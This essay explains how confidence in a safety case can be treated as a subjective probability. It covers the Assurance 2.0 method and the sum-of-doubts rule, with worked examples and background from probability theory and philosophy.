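# Confidence in a safety argument as a subjective probability, and the sum-of-doubts rule

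## What is a safety argument, and why ask how confident we are in it?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers also call it an assurance case, because the same form is used for security and other critical properties. Developers of aircraft software or nuclear protection systems write one to satisfy themselves that the system is safe and to convince the assessors who decide whether it goes into service. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, date the basic idea to the 1970s, when safety cases first had to explain how a system's design and the tests on it combine to make it safe. In the 1990s engineers began to lay out that explanation as a tree, with a broad claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

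A safety case usually concludes with an unqualified statement. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use the example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They point out that a reader who has followed the whole argument still wants to know how confident to be that the statement is true. One answer is a probability, and one way to get it is to put a number on each piece of evidence and work up through the argument to the conclusion. The sum-of-doubts rule is a way to do this upward calculation. Under the rule, doubt in a claim (one minus confidence in it) is at most the sum of the doubts in the premises that jointly entail it. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, built the rule into Assurance 2.0, their method for safety cases.

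### The parts of a case

A teenager named Jon asks his father if his friend Tim can drive him to the game, and the father wants to see a safety case for Tim. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) reworks this example from a tutorial by the safety researcher C. Michael Holloway.

The top claim, the conclusion of the whole argument, is that Tim is a safe driver. Four subclaims support it: Tim meets the legal requirements for driving, he has not been in an accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life right now would make him drive worse than usual. The top claim is the parent of all four. In a larger case, each subclaim could be the parent of further subclaims.

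Do the four subclaims settle the matter? Only if nothing else about Tim's driving matters, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that. They would want to see what the statistics say about young men at the wheel. So the argument needs one more premise, that these four topics are enough. A premise of this kind, which states the conditions under which a step holds, is a side-claim. In an engineering case the typical side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete and that the argument covers the hazards in combination as well as one at a time. Logically a side-claim is just another premise, since the step has the form

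$$(\text{side-claim} \wedge \text{subclaims}) \Rightarrow \text{parent claim}.$$

Engineers draw it separately because completeness is easy to take for granted.

Each branch ends in a leaf, which holds either an assumption or evidence, meaning an observation or measurement that bears on a claim. Suppose the father rings Tim's insurer and learns that the file lists no accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on writing evidence down as two claims, "something measured" (here, that the file lists no accidents) and "something useful" (that Tim has not been in an accident), because a mistake in inferring the second from the first is easy to miss. Tim's file could be clean even if he has had an accident, since people sometimes settle a scrape privately and never tell the insurer.

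Once somebody states that worry, it is a defeater, which is a reason why a claim, a step or a piece of evidence might fail. This one undercuts the evidence without showing that Tim ever hit anything. If a neighbour had seen him reverse into a parked car, that would be a stronger defeater, because it would contradict the claim outright. A defeater can also apply to a step in the argument. For example, nobody has mentioned the brakes on Tim's car. That omission doesn't affect his driving record, but it matters to a father deciding about a lift to the game.

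### Validity and soundness

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument about Tim is valid once it includes the side-claim. It would still be valid if Tim had wrecked three cars, because validity depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

In Assurance 2.0, checking validity is almost clerical. Every step is a simple implication, so the assessor needs to check that the tree is connected, that it has a single top claim, that every branch reaches a leaf, and that the claim each lower step establishes is exactly the one the step above it uses. An argument that establishes "no reported accidents" at one level and relies on "no accidents" at the next fails the last check.

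The main work is showing that the argument is sound. Nobody can know for certain that the premises of a real safety case are true, so Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a justification good enough to accept them as true. This justification must be "indefeasible", which means that the developers have dealt with every credible objection and no credible new information would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also count the argument's steps as premises, so the father has to justify both each thing he believes about Tim and the inference from those things to safe driving.

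### How Assurance 2.0 reaches a yes or a no

Assurance 2.0 makes "good enough to accept" a yes-or-no judgement by setting requirements for the argument's steps, its evidence and the handling of defeaters. Without these requirements, an assessor could easily treat it as a matter of degree.

Each step should be deductive, meaning that its premises guarantee the parent claim. Many safety cases instead use inductive steps, whose premises only make the parent claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby object that an inductive step must be missing a premise, or else it would be deductive, and that nobody can examine an unstated premise. They want the missing premise written down as a side-claim, an assumption or a defeater, even if only as "something missing here". They allow exceptions, asking that arguments be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

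Evidence has to pass a threshold, and a high probability for the claim is not sufficient to get it through. The 2020 paper shows why with a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether the outcome of a software test is correct. The claim $C$ is that the oracle is sound. The evidence $E$ is that engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. That seems fairly strong until someone asks whether the requirements have changed since then, and the answer is "yes, a little". A good record on the old requirements reveals nothing about how the oracle handles the new ones. Evidence has weight when it separates a claim from its negation. Write $p$ for the probability of seeing $E$ if $C$ is true, and $q$ for the probability of seeing it if $C$ is false. One measure of weight, due to the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

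$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}.$$

If an unsound oracle would have produced the same record as a sound one, the numerator is zero, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence is worthless as it stands. They do not prescribe a cut-off. Assessors may weigh evidence informally, in words like "high" and "low", as long as they then decide whether to accept it.

Finally, developers must deal with every defeater. They can refute it with another argument, or concede it and repair the case or the system. Sometimes they can do neither. For example, an aircraft system that tolerates two faults might one day suffer a third, even if there are good reasons to think that tolerating two is enough. Developers may then accept the defeater as a residual risk, after judging how likely the problem is and how bad it would be. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, add that someone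 has to count these risks. A risk above the threshold of concern cannot be accepted as residual, and small risks can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be tolerable but a hundred might not. Until a defeater is handled in one of these ways, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does everything that depends on that claim.

A case that meets all these demands is sound, and the assessors turn to numbers only after establishing this. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this order important because a calculation can't show that a hazard is missing from the list, so they want people to look for missing hazards before calculating anything.

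### Why a yes is not enough

Soundness "lacks graduation", as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, so two safety cases can both be sound even though we trust one more than the other. For example, a sound case for a piece of software might rest on tests that achieve "modified condition/decision coverage", a demanding standard under which the tests must show that each condition in the program's logic can change the outcome by itself. If we lower the threshold for evidence and accept tests that merely take every branch of the program at least once, the new case is also sound by that lower threshold, but anyone would trust it less.

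Engineers weaken safety arguments on purpose, because assurance is expensive and not every system needs the most rigorous kind. DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, sorts software into Design Assurance Levels from A, the most demanding, down to E. At levels A to C, developers must write both high-level requirements and low-level ones, which sit between the high-level requirements and the code. At level D they need only the high-level ones, so the argument goes from code to high-level requirements in one step. Both arguments can pass as deductive. The intuition behind the standard is that two short steps deserve more confidence than one long one, and that difference is lost if we only judge each argument "sound". IEC 61508, for programmable electronic systems, and ISO 26262, for cars, each have four graded levels of their own.

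With a measure of confidence, developers could decide where to save effort and see how much confidence they would lose by doing so. They could also identify the weakest part of an argument and tell when further work would add little confidence. Barrett and colleagues note that developers of frontier AI have no equivalent of DO-178C specifying how much rigour a given risk calls for, so they must work it out for themselves.

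People disagree about whether the measure should be a number, since numbers can suggest a precision that nobody has. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example on each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the words "fair chance" differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to a strategic failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers expressed serious worries in words about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low. Together, the cases are a reasonable argument for using numbers and a strong one against using them to overrule an engineer who has a specific objection.

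### A probability inside the claim, or about it

The claim "The system fails less than once in 1,000 demands" contains a probability, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. The claim is still either true or false, and the argument for it has to establish that particular figure, for instance by statistical testing. In the statement "We are 95% confident that the system has no critical fault", the claim is only that there is no critical fault, and the 95% describes how strongly an assessor believes it.

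Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety argument to confidence in a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. Past records show that such forecasts are wrong one time in twenty, so the forecaster can add, "and I am 95% confident in the forecast". The 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is, not the weather. Even if the forecast were itself a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun, we could still ask how much to trust it. Safety claims can also involve two probabilities, as when an assessor is 95% confident that a system's reliability is better than 99.9%.

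The two are easy to confuse when the figures match. Being 99.9% confident that a system has no critical fault is not the same as believing that it works 99.9% of the time. They are connected, though, and the 2022 report shows how. Call a system faulty if it has a fault that could cause a critical failure. A system that is not faulty never fails critically, by definition, so all the risk comes from the possibility that it is faulty:

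$$P(\text{failure on a demand}) = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{faulty}) \times (1 - \text{confidence that it is not faulty}).$$

If we are 90% confident that there is no such fault, and tests show that even a faulty system would fail at most once in 100 demands, then the chance of failure on a given demand is at most $0.01 \times 0.1$, or one in 1,000. On Bloomfield and Rushby's reading, early nuclear regulators gave no credit for this kind of confidence and asked for enough testing to establish the one in 1,000 directly, which costs much more. The formula assumes that beliefs about its two factors are independent, which needs separate justification.

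Without prior confidence, it is impractical to show that an aircraft is safe enough. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is likely in the whole operational life of an aircraft type, which comes to about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. A tester who has seen $n$ hours without a failure, and knows nothing else, can give only about even odds of another $n$ failure-free hours. A tester who began with 95% confidence that there were no critical faults can expect something like $10n$ more. The safety case is supposed to provide that initial confidence.

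When a decision depends on a specific failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby advise stating the rate in the claim and arguing for that claim. The sum-of-doubts rule deals instead with the probability that the claim is true.

### Where the calculation comes from

The 2020 paper, subtitled a manifesto, gives both of the calculations that Assurance 2.0 came to use in a couple of sentences. It offers the product rule, which multiplies the confidences in the subclaims, for deductive steps with independent subclaims. It offers the sum of doubts, which Bloomfield and Rushby took from Ernest Adams's textbook *A Primer of Probability Logic* (1998), as the fallback for steps that are not deductive. This is odd, because the rule needs premises that entail the conclusion. The 2022 report, revised in May 2024, corrects this by deriving both calculations for deductive steps. It presents the sum of doubts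 as the more cautious of the two and describes software that carries the numbers up the tree. Bloomfield and Rushby recommended both calculations for general use until 2025.

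## Why can confidence in soundness be a subjective probability?

The product rule and the sum of doubts both use the mathematics of probability. Most people first learn probability as a frequency, such as a fair coin landing heads in about half of a long run of tosses. Frequencies are little help with a claim such as "this system has no critical fault", because there is only one system and it either has such a fault or doesn't. An engineer who is 95% confident in the claim doesn't mean that 95 copies in 100 are free of critical faults, since copies of the same software have the same faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something. Confidence in a claim $X$, written $P(X)$, is the assessor's estimate of how likely $X$ is to be true.

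It isn't obvious that strength of belief should obey the laws of probability. Someone can feel very confident in a claim and also quite worried that it's false, and psychologically the two feelings don't have to add up to 100%. The best-known argument that they should add up to 100% is about betting.

### Ramsey, de Finetti and the price of a bet

Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926, proposed to measure a belief by what a person would do because of it. One of his examples is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one road is probably right but could walk across a field to ask. Let $r$ be the value of arriving at the right place, $w$ the value of arriving at the wrong one, and $f(d)$ the nuisance of walking a distance $d$ to ask. If the traveller's confidence in the road is $p$, carrying on is worth $pr + (1-p)w$ and asking is worth $r - f(d)$. At the distance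 where the traveller is only just willing to ask, these are equal, which gives

$$1 - p = \frac{f(d)}{r - w}.$$

The left-hand side is the traveller's doubt. We could measure doubt in a safety claim the same way, by dividing the value of a test that would settle the claim by the cost of a wrong decision.

Bruno de Finetti, who worked independently of Ramsey, identified a person's degree of belief in a claim with the price, $q$ dollars, at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. This price is their "betting quotient" for the claim.

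Suppose Jon's father puts his confidence that Tim is a safe driver at 0.80 and his doubt at 0.30. By his own figures, $0.80 is a fair price for a ticket on "safe" and $0.30 is a fair price for a ticket on "not safe". A bookmaker sells him both tickets at those prices.

| | Ticket on "safe" | Ticket on "not safe" | Father's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim is a safe driver | +$0.20 | −$0.30 | −$0.10 |
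| Tim is not a safe driver | −$0.80 | +$0.70 | −$0.10 |

The father has paid $1.10 for a pair of tickets that always returns exactly $1, so he loses $0.10 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If he lowers his doubt to 0.10, he still loses $0.10, because the bookmaker can buy both tickets from him for $0.90 and collect $1. With confidence at 0.80, he avoids a sure loss on these tickets only if his doubt is 0.20.

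The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that any betting quotients that break the axioms of probability allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny (whose measure of evidential weight Assurance 2.0 uses) and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved a converse, that no such set of bets exists if the quotients obey the axioms, at least with suitable restrictions on the bets. De Finetti called beliefs that avoid a Dutch book "coherent".

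One objection is that the father can refuse to bet. Another is that a bookmaker who took the other side of both bets would hand him a sure ten cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek uses this symmetry to construct a "Czech Book" argument, which concludes that people ought to break the axioms. He also repairs the original argument by assuming that people accept any bet that looks fair or favourable to them. Coherent people can then take sure gains too, and only incoherent people are exposed to sure losses.

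A bet on a safety claim may never be settled, because a critical fault can stay hidden for the whole life of a system. So the betting is best read as a test of consistency, which is how both Ramsey and de Finetti understood it. The father, for example, has valued a guaranteed dollar at $1.10. If he then weighs the cost of a taxi against the risk of letting Tim drive, his answer will depend on whether he uses his confidence or his doubt.

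### Arguments without bets

The physicist Richard Cox published a different argument in 1946. He assumed that the plausibility of a claim is a single real number, that this number determines the plausibility of the claim's negation, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and of B given A. He then argued that anyone who gets the same answer by every route of reasoning must be using probabilities, perhaps on a different scale. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern later found a finite counterexample, so his argument needs further technical assumptions. For safety cases, the more serious objection is that Cox assumes a single number can represent what an assessor knows, which critics of confidence figures deny.

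In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument for coherence based on accuracy. A belief's penalty is the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If Tim is a safe driver, the father's 0.80 that he is and 0.30 that he isn't have a total penalty of $0.2^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.13$. If Tim is not a safe driver, the total is $0.8^2 + 0.7^2 = 1.13$. Changing the figures to 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to one, lowers the totals to 0.125 and 1.125, so the father would be closer to the truth in both cases. Joyce proved that, under certain conditions on the penalty, every incoherent set of beliefs has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every case.

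The argument depends on the choice of penalty. If we use plain distance instead of its square, both pairs of figures score 0.5 if Tim is safe and 1.5 if he isn't, so the father has no reason to change. The usual defence of squaring is that plain distance rewards exaggeration, because a person who is 80% confident can expect the best score by reporting 100%. But calculating that expectation already requires us to treat the 80% as a probability.

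None of these arguments is conclusive, though their weaknesses differ. They also require only that an assessor's probabilities be consistent, so an assessor who has 99% confidence in a very unsafe system and 1% doubt satisfies all of them.

### What is the probability about?

A "95%" written next to a safety case could mean that the top claim is probably true, that the argument is probably sound, or that the evidence at some leaf strongly supports its claim. One of these can easily hold when another does not.

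Confidence in the top claim is the probability that Tim is a safe driver. Confidence in soundness, in the logician's sense, is the probability that all the premises are true and that together they entail the top claim. A sound argument guarantees its conclusion, but Tim could drive safely even if the insurer's file were wrong, so

$$P(\text{top claim is true}) \ge P(\text{argument is sound}).$$

In Assurance 2.0, assessors can judge an argument sound and still be unsure whether the premises they accepted are true. A subjective probability makes sense for that uncertainty. They don't need one for soundness itself, because soundness is their own verdict.

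At a leaf, we need to distinguish how probable the claim is from how much the evidence raised that probability. Bloomfield and Rushby use $P(C \mid E)$, the probability of the useful claim $C$ given the measured claim $E$, as the figure that goes up the tree. They judge the evidence itself by comparing $P(E \mid C)$ with $P(E \mid \neg C)$. The two assessments can differ widely. In their example, which uses invented numbers, software that has passed its tests is correct with probability 99.49%. Correct software would pass with probability 98.53% and incorrect software with probability 33.07%, so a pass is only about three times as likely if the software is correct. The high figure comes mostly from the starting assumptions, which already made the software about 98.5% likely to be correct. Even if the software had failed its tests, the probability that it is correct would still be 59.21% under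 the model.

Writers on confidence slide between these meanings. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the probability that a claim is true, but towards the end of their 2025 report they borrow a formula from the International Atomic Energy Agency for a system's overall risk:

$$R = P_{ok} \times R_{ok} + (1 - P_{ok}) \times R_{\neg ok}.$$

Here $P_{ok}$ is "the probability our assurance argument is correct (i.e., our confidence in it)", $R_{ok}$ is the risk given the argument, and $R_{\neg ok}$ is the risk without it. The probability is now about the argument. Suppose $R_{ok}$ is 0.0001 and $R_{\neg ok}$ is 0.01, and that we are 95% confident in the argument but 99% confident in the claim. The formula gives a risk of about 0.0006. Using the 99% by mistake would give about 0.0002, a third as much.

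Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to a weather forecaster's record, which suggests a meaning closer to the reliability of the method that produced the claim. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) describes logical soundness as the "main measure of confidence" in Assurance 2.0, which makes confidence a verdict rather than a probability. The sum-of-doubts rule requires the simplest of these meanings, the probability that a given claim is true.

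### Doubt as a number and doubt as a worry

Doubt in a claim is the probability that the claim is false:

$$\text{doubt}(X) = P(\neg X) = 1 - P(X).$$

In ordinary speech and in safety engineering, a doubt can also be a worry that somebody raises. Hafver and colleagues explain defeaters as "doubts or objections that could topple the argument". We can infer little about the probability from the number of worries. Fifty complaints about coding style may not raise the chance of a critical failure at all. But a single neighbour's report of seeing Tim hit a parked car greatly raises the chance that he has had an accident. The sum-of-doubts rule adds probabilities, so anyone who reads "doubts" as "worries" will misunderstand it.

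For this reason Bloomfield and Rushby, who had long written about "residual doubts", said in 2025 that they now prefer "residual concerns" and keep "doubt" for the number, though they use the old phrase again two pages later. They connect the two by considering every scenario that is consistent with what the assessors know, each with its own probability. Confidence in a claim is the total probability of the scenarios where it is true. Doubt is the total for the scenarios where it is false, and each of those scenarios is a concern.

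This definition is narrower than what people usually mean by a worry. For example, the possibility that the insurer may have mixed up Tim's file with someone else's is a good reason to distrust the file. But Tim might have a clean record anyway, so the mix-up isn't a scenario in which he has had an accident.

When new evidence rules out a concern, the probabilities of the remaining scenarios have to be rescaled so that they add up to one. Suppose the doubt in a claim is 0.20, made up of two concerns with a probability of 0.10 each. If evidence rules one of them out, the remaining doubt is $0.10/0.90$, or about 0.11, rather than 0.10. Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams, which show confidence as the area of the concerns eliminated, leave out this adjustment.

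### Can we be unsure about logic?

A sound argument must be valid. Validity is a matter of logic, and the standard axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of one. If the premises about Tim entail that he is a safe driver, then "if these premises are true, Tim is a safe driver" is a logical truth. A father whose probabilities follow these axioms must be certain of it, even if he has never thought it through. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

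That is easy to accept for five premises about a teenager, but harder for software. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples of a claim is that an implementation is correct with respect to its specification. If the specification is formal and the programming language has a precise meaning, whether the claim is true is a mathematical question. On a strict reading of the axiom, confidence in it can then only be one or zero. An engineer who is halfway through the proof and reports a confidence of 0.9 violates the axiom, although 0.9 may be a sensible summary of how the proof is going.

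If the code is correct, a bookmaker could in principle make a sure ten cents from the engineer by paying $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if the code is correct. But the bookmaker would have to know the result of the proof to know which side of the bet to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara, and adds that for someone with no idea whether a statement is a logical truth, a confidence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than certainty. The axiom also comes in several strengths. The weakest version requires certainty only about tautologies of propositional logic, such as "Tim is insured or he isn't", while the strongest requires it about every necessary truth.

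In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the requirement by replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as a person knows. People must then be certain of a logical truth only if they know it is true. The same change fixes the betting argument, because a loss now counts as "sure" only if it occurs in every possibility the person hasn't ruled out. Robbie Williams later made a similar change to the accuracy argument.

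Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, developed the idea in 1983. He was trying to explain how scientists can gain confidence in a theory when they discover that it entails something they have known for years. His solution was to treat "A entails B" as a basic statement with a probability of its own, as if it were a fact about the weather. To make the statement behave like an entailment, he required that

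$$P(A \wedge B \wedge [A \text{ entails } B]) = P(A \wedge [A \text{ entails } B]).$$

Anyone who accepts A and accepts that A entails B assigns zero probability to B being false. If A is the premises of a safety argument and B is its top claim, doubt about whether A entails B counts as one more doubt alongside the doubts about the premises.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. The paper proves that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. This is a Dutch book argument for reasoners with finite time. But the guarantee covers the long run, so an engineer can't use it to check whether today's 0.9 should have been 0.8.

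Assurance 2.0 avoids most of the problem because assessors check that the argument is valid before they assign probabilities. By then they know the relevant logical truths, so even under Hacking's relaxed rule they must be certain of them. Their remaining uncertainty is about whether the premises are true. A formal proof about software fits the same pattern if the developers include "the proof tool works correctly" among the premises, because nobody expects to know a claim about a piece of software by logic alone.

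Sometimes an assessor distrusts a step for reasons that have little to do with logic. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the step from "the tests achieved the specified coverage" to "the software contains no unreachable code", and suppose that the assessor has only 95% confidence in it. The other 5% is doubt about a theory of testing, and people can reasonably be unsure about such theories.

### One number for two kinds of ignorance

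A doubt of 0.3 could mean that there is evidence against the claim or that there isn't much evidence either way. Many researchers think a measure of confidence should distinguish between these cases, and two formal theories do.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets us assign some of our belief to "could be either". Suppose the insurer's file shows no accidents, and Jon's father thinks there is a 70% chance that the file is complete. If it isn't complete, he learns nothing from it. He puts 0.7 on "no accident", 0 on "accident" and 0.3 on "either". Suppose instead that the neighbour's story leads him to put 0.7 on "no accident" and 0.3 on "accident". His belief in "no accident" is 0.7 in both situations, but its plausibility, which the theory defines as one minus the belief in its negation, is 1 in the first and 0.7 in the second. A single probability of 0.7 would hide this difference. The example also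 breaks one of Cox's assumptions, since a belief of 0.7 in "no accident" can go with a belief of 0 or of 0.3 in "accident".

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic describes an opinion with three numbers that add up to one, for belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. When the evidence consists of $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the standard conversion is

$$b = \frac{s}{s+f+2}, \qquad d = \frac{f}{s+f+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{s+f+2}.$$

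Suppose the claim is that a pump will start the next time it is needed. If there are no records, the opinion is $(0, 0, 1)$. If the pump has started in 49 of 98 attempts, the opinion is $(0.49, 0.49, 0.02)$. Jøsang turns an opinion into one probability by adding a share of the uncertainty to the belief. If that share is half, both opinions give a probability of 0.5.

Ordinary probability theory can also express this difference, by tracking how a belief responds to evidence. If the pump starts on the next attempt, someone with no records and no initial preference should move from 0.5 to about 0.67, but someone with 98 records should move only to about 0.505. A full probability model therefore contains this information, but an assessor loses it by writing "0.5" at a leaf and carrying only that number upwards.

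The richer theories also have problems, mostly with combining evidence. Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors who examine the same patient. Both give a brain tumour a probability of 0.01, but one gives 0.99 to meningitis and the other gives 0.99 to concussion. Dempster's rule for combining independent sources discards the combinations that conflict and scales up the rest. The tumour is the only diagnosis the doctors share, so the rule makes it certain, although both thought it very unlikely. Researchers have proposed many replacement rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take their number as a sign that there is no agreement on how to apply the theory.

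Hafver and colleagues, most of whom work at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, presented another option at the 2025 European Safety and Reliability Conference (ESREL). They object that a number "does not reveal how it was assigned", so that anyone who receives it further up the argument can't tell how much to trust it. They would drop the numbers and rate the strength of the knowledge behind each leaf. Knowledge counts as strong if it passes four tests:

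- **Direction:** the evidence points consistently one way, there is enough of it, and somebody has actively looked for evidence on the other side.
- **Interpretation:** its meaning is uncontroversial, and the assessors have looked for biases and unstated assumptions.
- **Source:** it comes from a trusted party without a conflict of interest, or such a party has verified it.
- **Method:** the methods are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

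If the knowledge is strong, the assessor marks the claim true or false. If the knowledge is weak, the assessor may still assume the claim, provided someone can enforce it or would notice if it stopped holding. The assessor marks every other claim "uncertain". The assessor then uses three-valued logic to assign values to the claims higher in the argument, with a special rule for the justification of a step. When the justification is true, the parent claim takes the value of the argument below it. When the justification is false or uncertain, the parent is uncertain, because a bad justification doesn't make the conclusion false.

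Hafver and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that it detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. Tests show that it matches experts who look at the same photographs, and Hafver and colleagues rate that knowledge as strong. But experts might find more cracks on site than they do in photographs. Nobody knows whether this defeater is true, so the top claim is uncertain too.

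That verdict is honest and points straight at the study someone needs to run. It also shows the cost of the method, which its designers have not yet tried on real cases. A single uncertain leaf can make the whole case uncertain, and among the cases that pass, nothing distinguishes a strong one from a barely adequate one. Developers wanted a measure of confidence largely to make that distinction. Hafver and colleagues reply that nobody should accept an argument with uncertainties left in it. They mention that their rule has a probabilistic version,

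$$P(\text{claim}) = 0.5 + P(\text{justification}) \times \big(P(\text{argument}) - 0.5\big),$$

which gives a claim 0.5, the figure for complete ignorance, when the justification of its step is certainly false. They warn against using it, though, because the figures would look more precise than the knowledge behind them.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer all these proposals by separating the jobs involved in an assessment. In their view, methods based on Dempster-Shafer theory or subjective logic rely on one calculation to check the logic, weigh the objections and measure the strength of the argument. In Assurance 2.0, developers deal with defeaters before anyone assigns numbers, so by then the case is "entirely positive" and doesn't need a separate number for disbelief. In the example of Tim, the neighbour's story would have stopped the assessment until someone had spoken to the neighbour.

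This answers half of the objection well. If the process works, a doubt of 0.3 at a leaf no longer hides an unanswered report of an accident. The number can still hide how little anyone knows, because an assessor can write a confidence of 0.95 after three tests or three thousand, and the calculation treats both figures the same. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a written justification when an assessor puts a number on a residual concern. A written justification would help at every leaf, and Hafver and colleagues' four tests would be a reasonable template for it.

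## Why is doubt in a conclusion at most the sum of the doubts in its premises?

In *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995), the philosopher Dorothy Edgington starts by asking how much someone should believe the conclusion of an argument when they can see that it is valid but are unsure of its premises. She finds a plausible answer, provided that we treat uncertainty as probability. The sum-of-doubts rule needs little more than her basic principle that if a list of possibilities covers every case without overlap, their probabilities add up to one.

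### The derivation

The claim that a fire pump will deliver water at the next fire rests on three premises: the motor runs, the power supply is live and the valve opens. For simplicity, suppose we are certain that the pump needs all three and nothing else. An engineer has a confidence of 0.90 in the motor, 0.85 in the power supply and 0.80 in the valve, so the doubts are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20.

The argument is valid, so the pump delivers water in every scenario where all three premises are true. If the conclusion is false in a scenario, at least one premise is also false in that scenario. A set of scenarios can't be more probable than a set that contains it, so doubt in the conclusion is at most the probability that at least one premise is false.

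Now add up the three doubts. A scenario in which only the valve sticks contributes its probability once, through the doubt about the valve. A scenario in which the valve sticks and the motor fails contributes twice. No scenario with a false premise gets left out, and some get counted more than once, so the sum is at least as large as the probability that something is false. Writing $A_1, \dots, A_n$ for the premises and $C$ for the conclusion, we have

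$$P(\neg C) \;\le\; P(\neg A_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg A_n) \;\le\; P(\neg A_1) + \dots + P(\neg A_n).$$

For the pump, the sum is 0.45. If the sum exceeds one, we replace it with one, since no probability can be larger.

The sum is also the average number of false premises per scenario, which is 0.45 when the engineer's scenarios are weighted by their probabilities. The share of scenarios with at least one false premise can't be higher than that, and it is lower if false premises occur together in some scenarios.

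We can restate the rule in terms of confidence by subtracting both sides from one:

$$P(C) \;\ge\; \max\Big(0,\; P(A_1) + \dots + P(A_n) - (n-1)\Big).$$

The three confidences add up to 2.55, and taking away 2 leaves 0.55. This is the same result as $1 - 0.45$.

The derivation uses two inequalities, and each can make the rule overstate the doubt. One counts overlapping failures more than once. The other treats the conclusion as false whenever a premise is, although a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it fails, as with Tim's driving. Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence in the conclusion as approximately equal to confidence that all its premises are true, and Barrett and colleagues write an equals sign. Entailment shows only that confidence in the conclusion is at least as high as confidence that all the premises are true. The lower bound therefore still holds, but the premises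 put no upper limit on confidence in the conclusion. The pump is a special case because it needs all three parts, so its conclusion is true in exactly the scenarios where all the premises are true.

### Boole, Fréchet and Adams

The mathematics is much older than safety cases. George Boole gave limits on the probability of a conjunction in 1854, calling them the "major" and "minor" limits. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived such limits explicitly some eighty years later. Fréchet (1935), in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*, is the usual source for what mathematicians now call the Fréchet or Boole–Fréchet bounds:

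$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i) - (n-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \;\le\; \min_i P(A_i).$$

The left-hand side is the sum-of-doubts rule expressed in terms of confidence, as Bloomfield and Rushby note in their 2025 report. The right-hand side holds because the premises can't all be true unless the least probable one is. The pump's parts can't all work more often than its valve does. Together, the two bounds put the probability that all three premises hold between 0.55 and 0.80.

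Boole and Fréchet dealt with combinations of events, but in the 1960s logicians turned the lower bound into a theorem about arguments. Adams and Levine, who call doubt "uncertainty", stated it in the form that Bloomfield and Rushby later borrowed in their 1975 paper *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*. They cite proofs by Adams in 1965 and Patrick Suppes in 1966, and add that probability theorists apparently knew the theorem already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits it to Suppes.

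Adams and Levine also state a partial converse. Suppose the premises are consistent and each is essential, meaning that the conclusion would not follow without it. Then for any doubts in the premises, some assignment of probabilities makes the doubt in the conclusion equal to their sum, or to one if the sum is larger than one.

We can see why by building the assignment. If a premise is essential, there must be a scenario in which all the other premises are true and the conclusion is false. In that scenario the premise itself is false, because otherwise the conclusion would have to be true. So for each premise there is a scenario in which it alone fails and takes the conclusion with it. Give each of these scenarios a probability equal to the doubt in its premise, and give whatever is left to a scenario in which everything is true. Every premise now has the right doubt, and the doubt in the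 conclusion is the full sum. (If the sum is more than one there isn't enough probability to go round, and a similar construction with some overlap makes the conclusion certainly false.)

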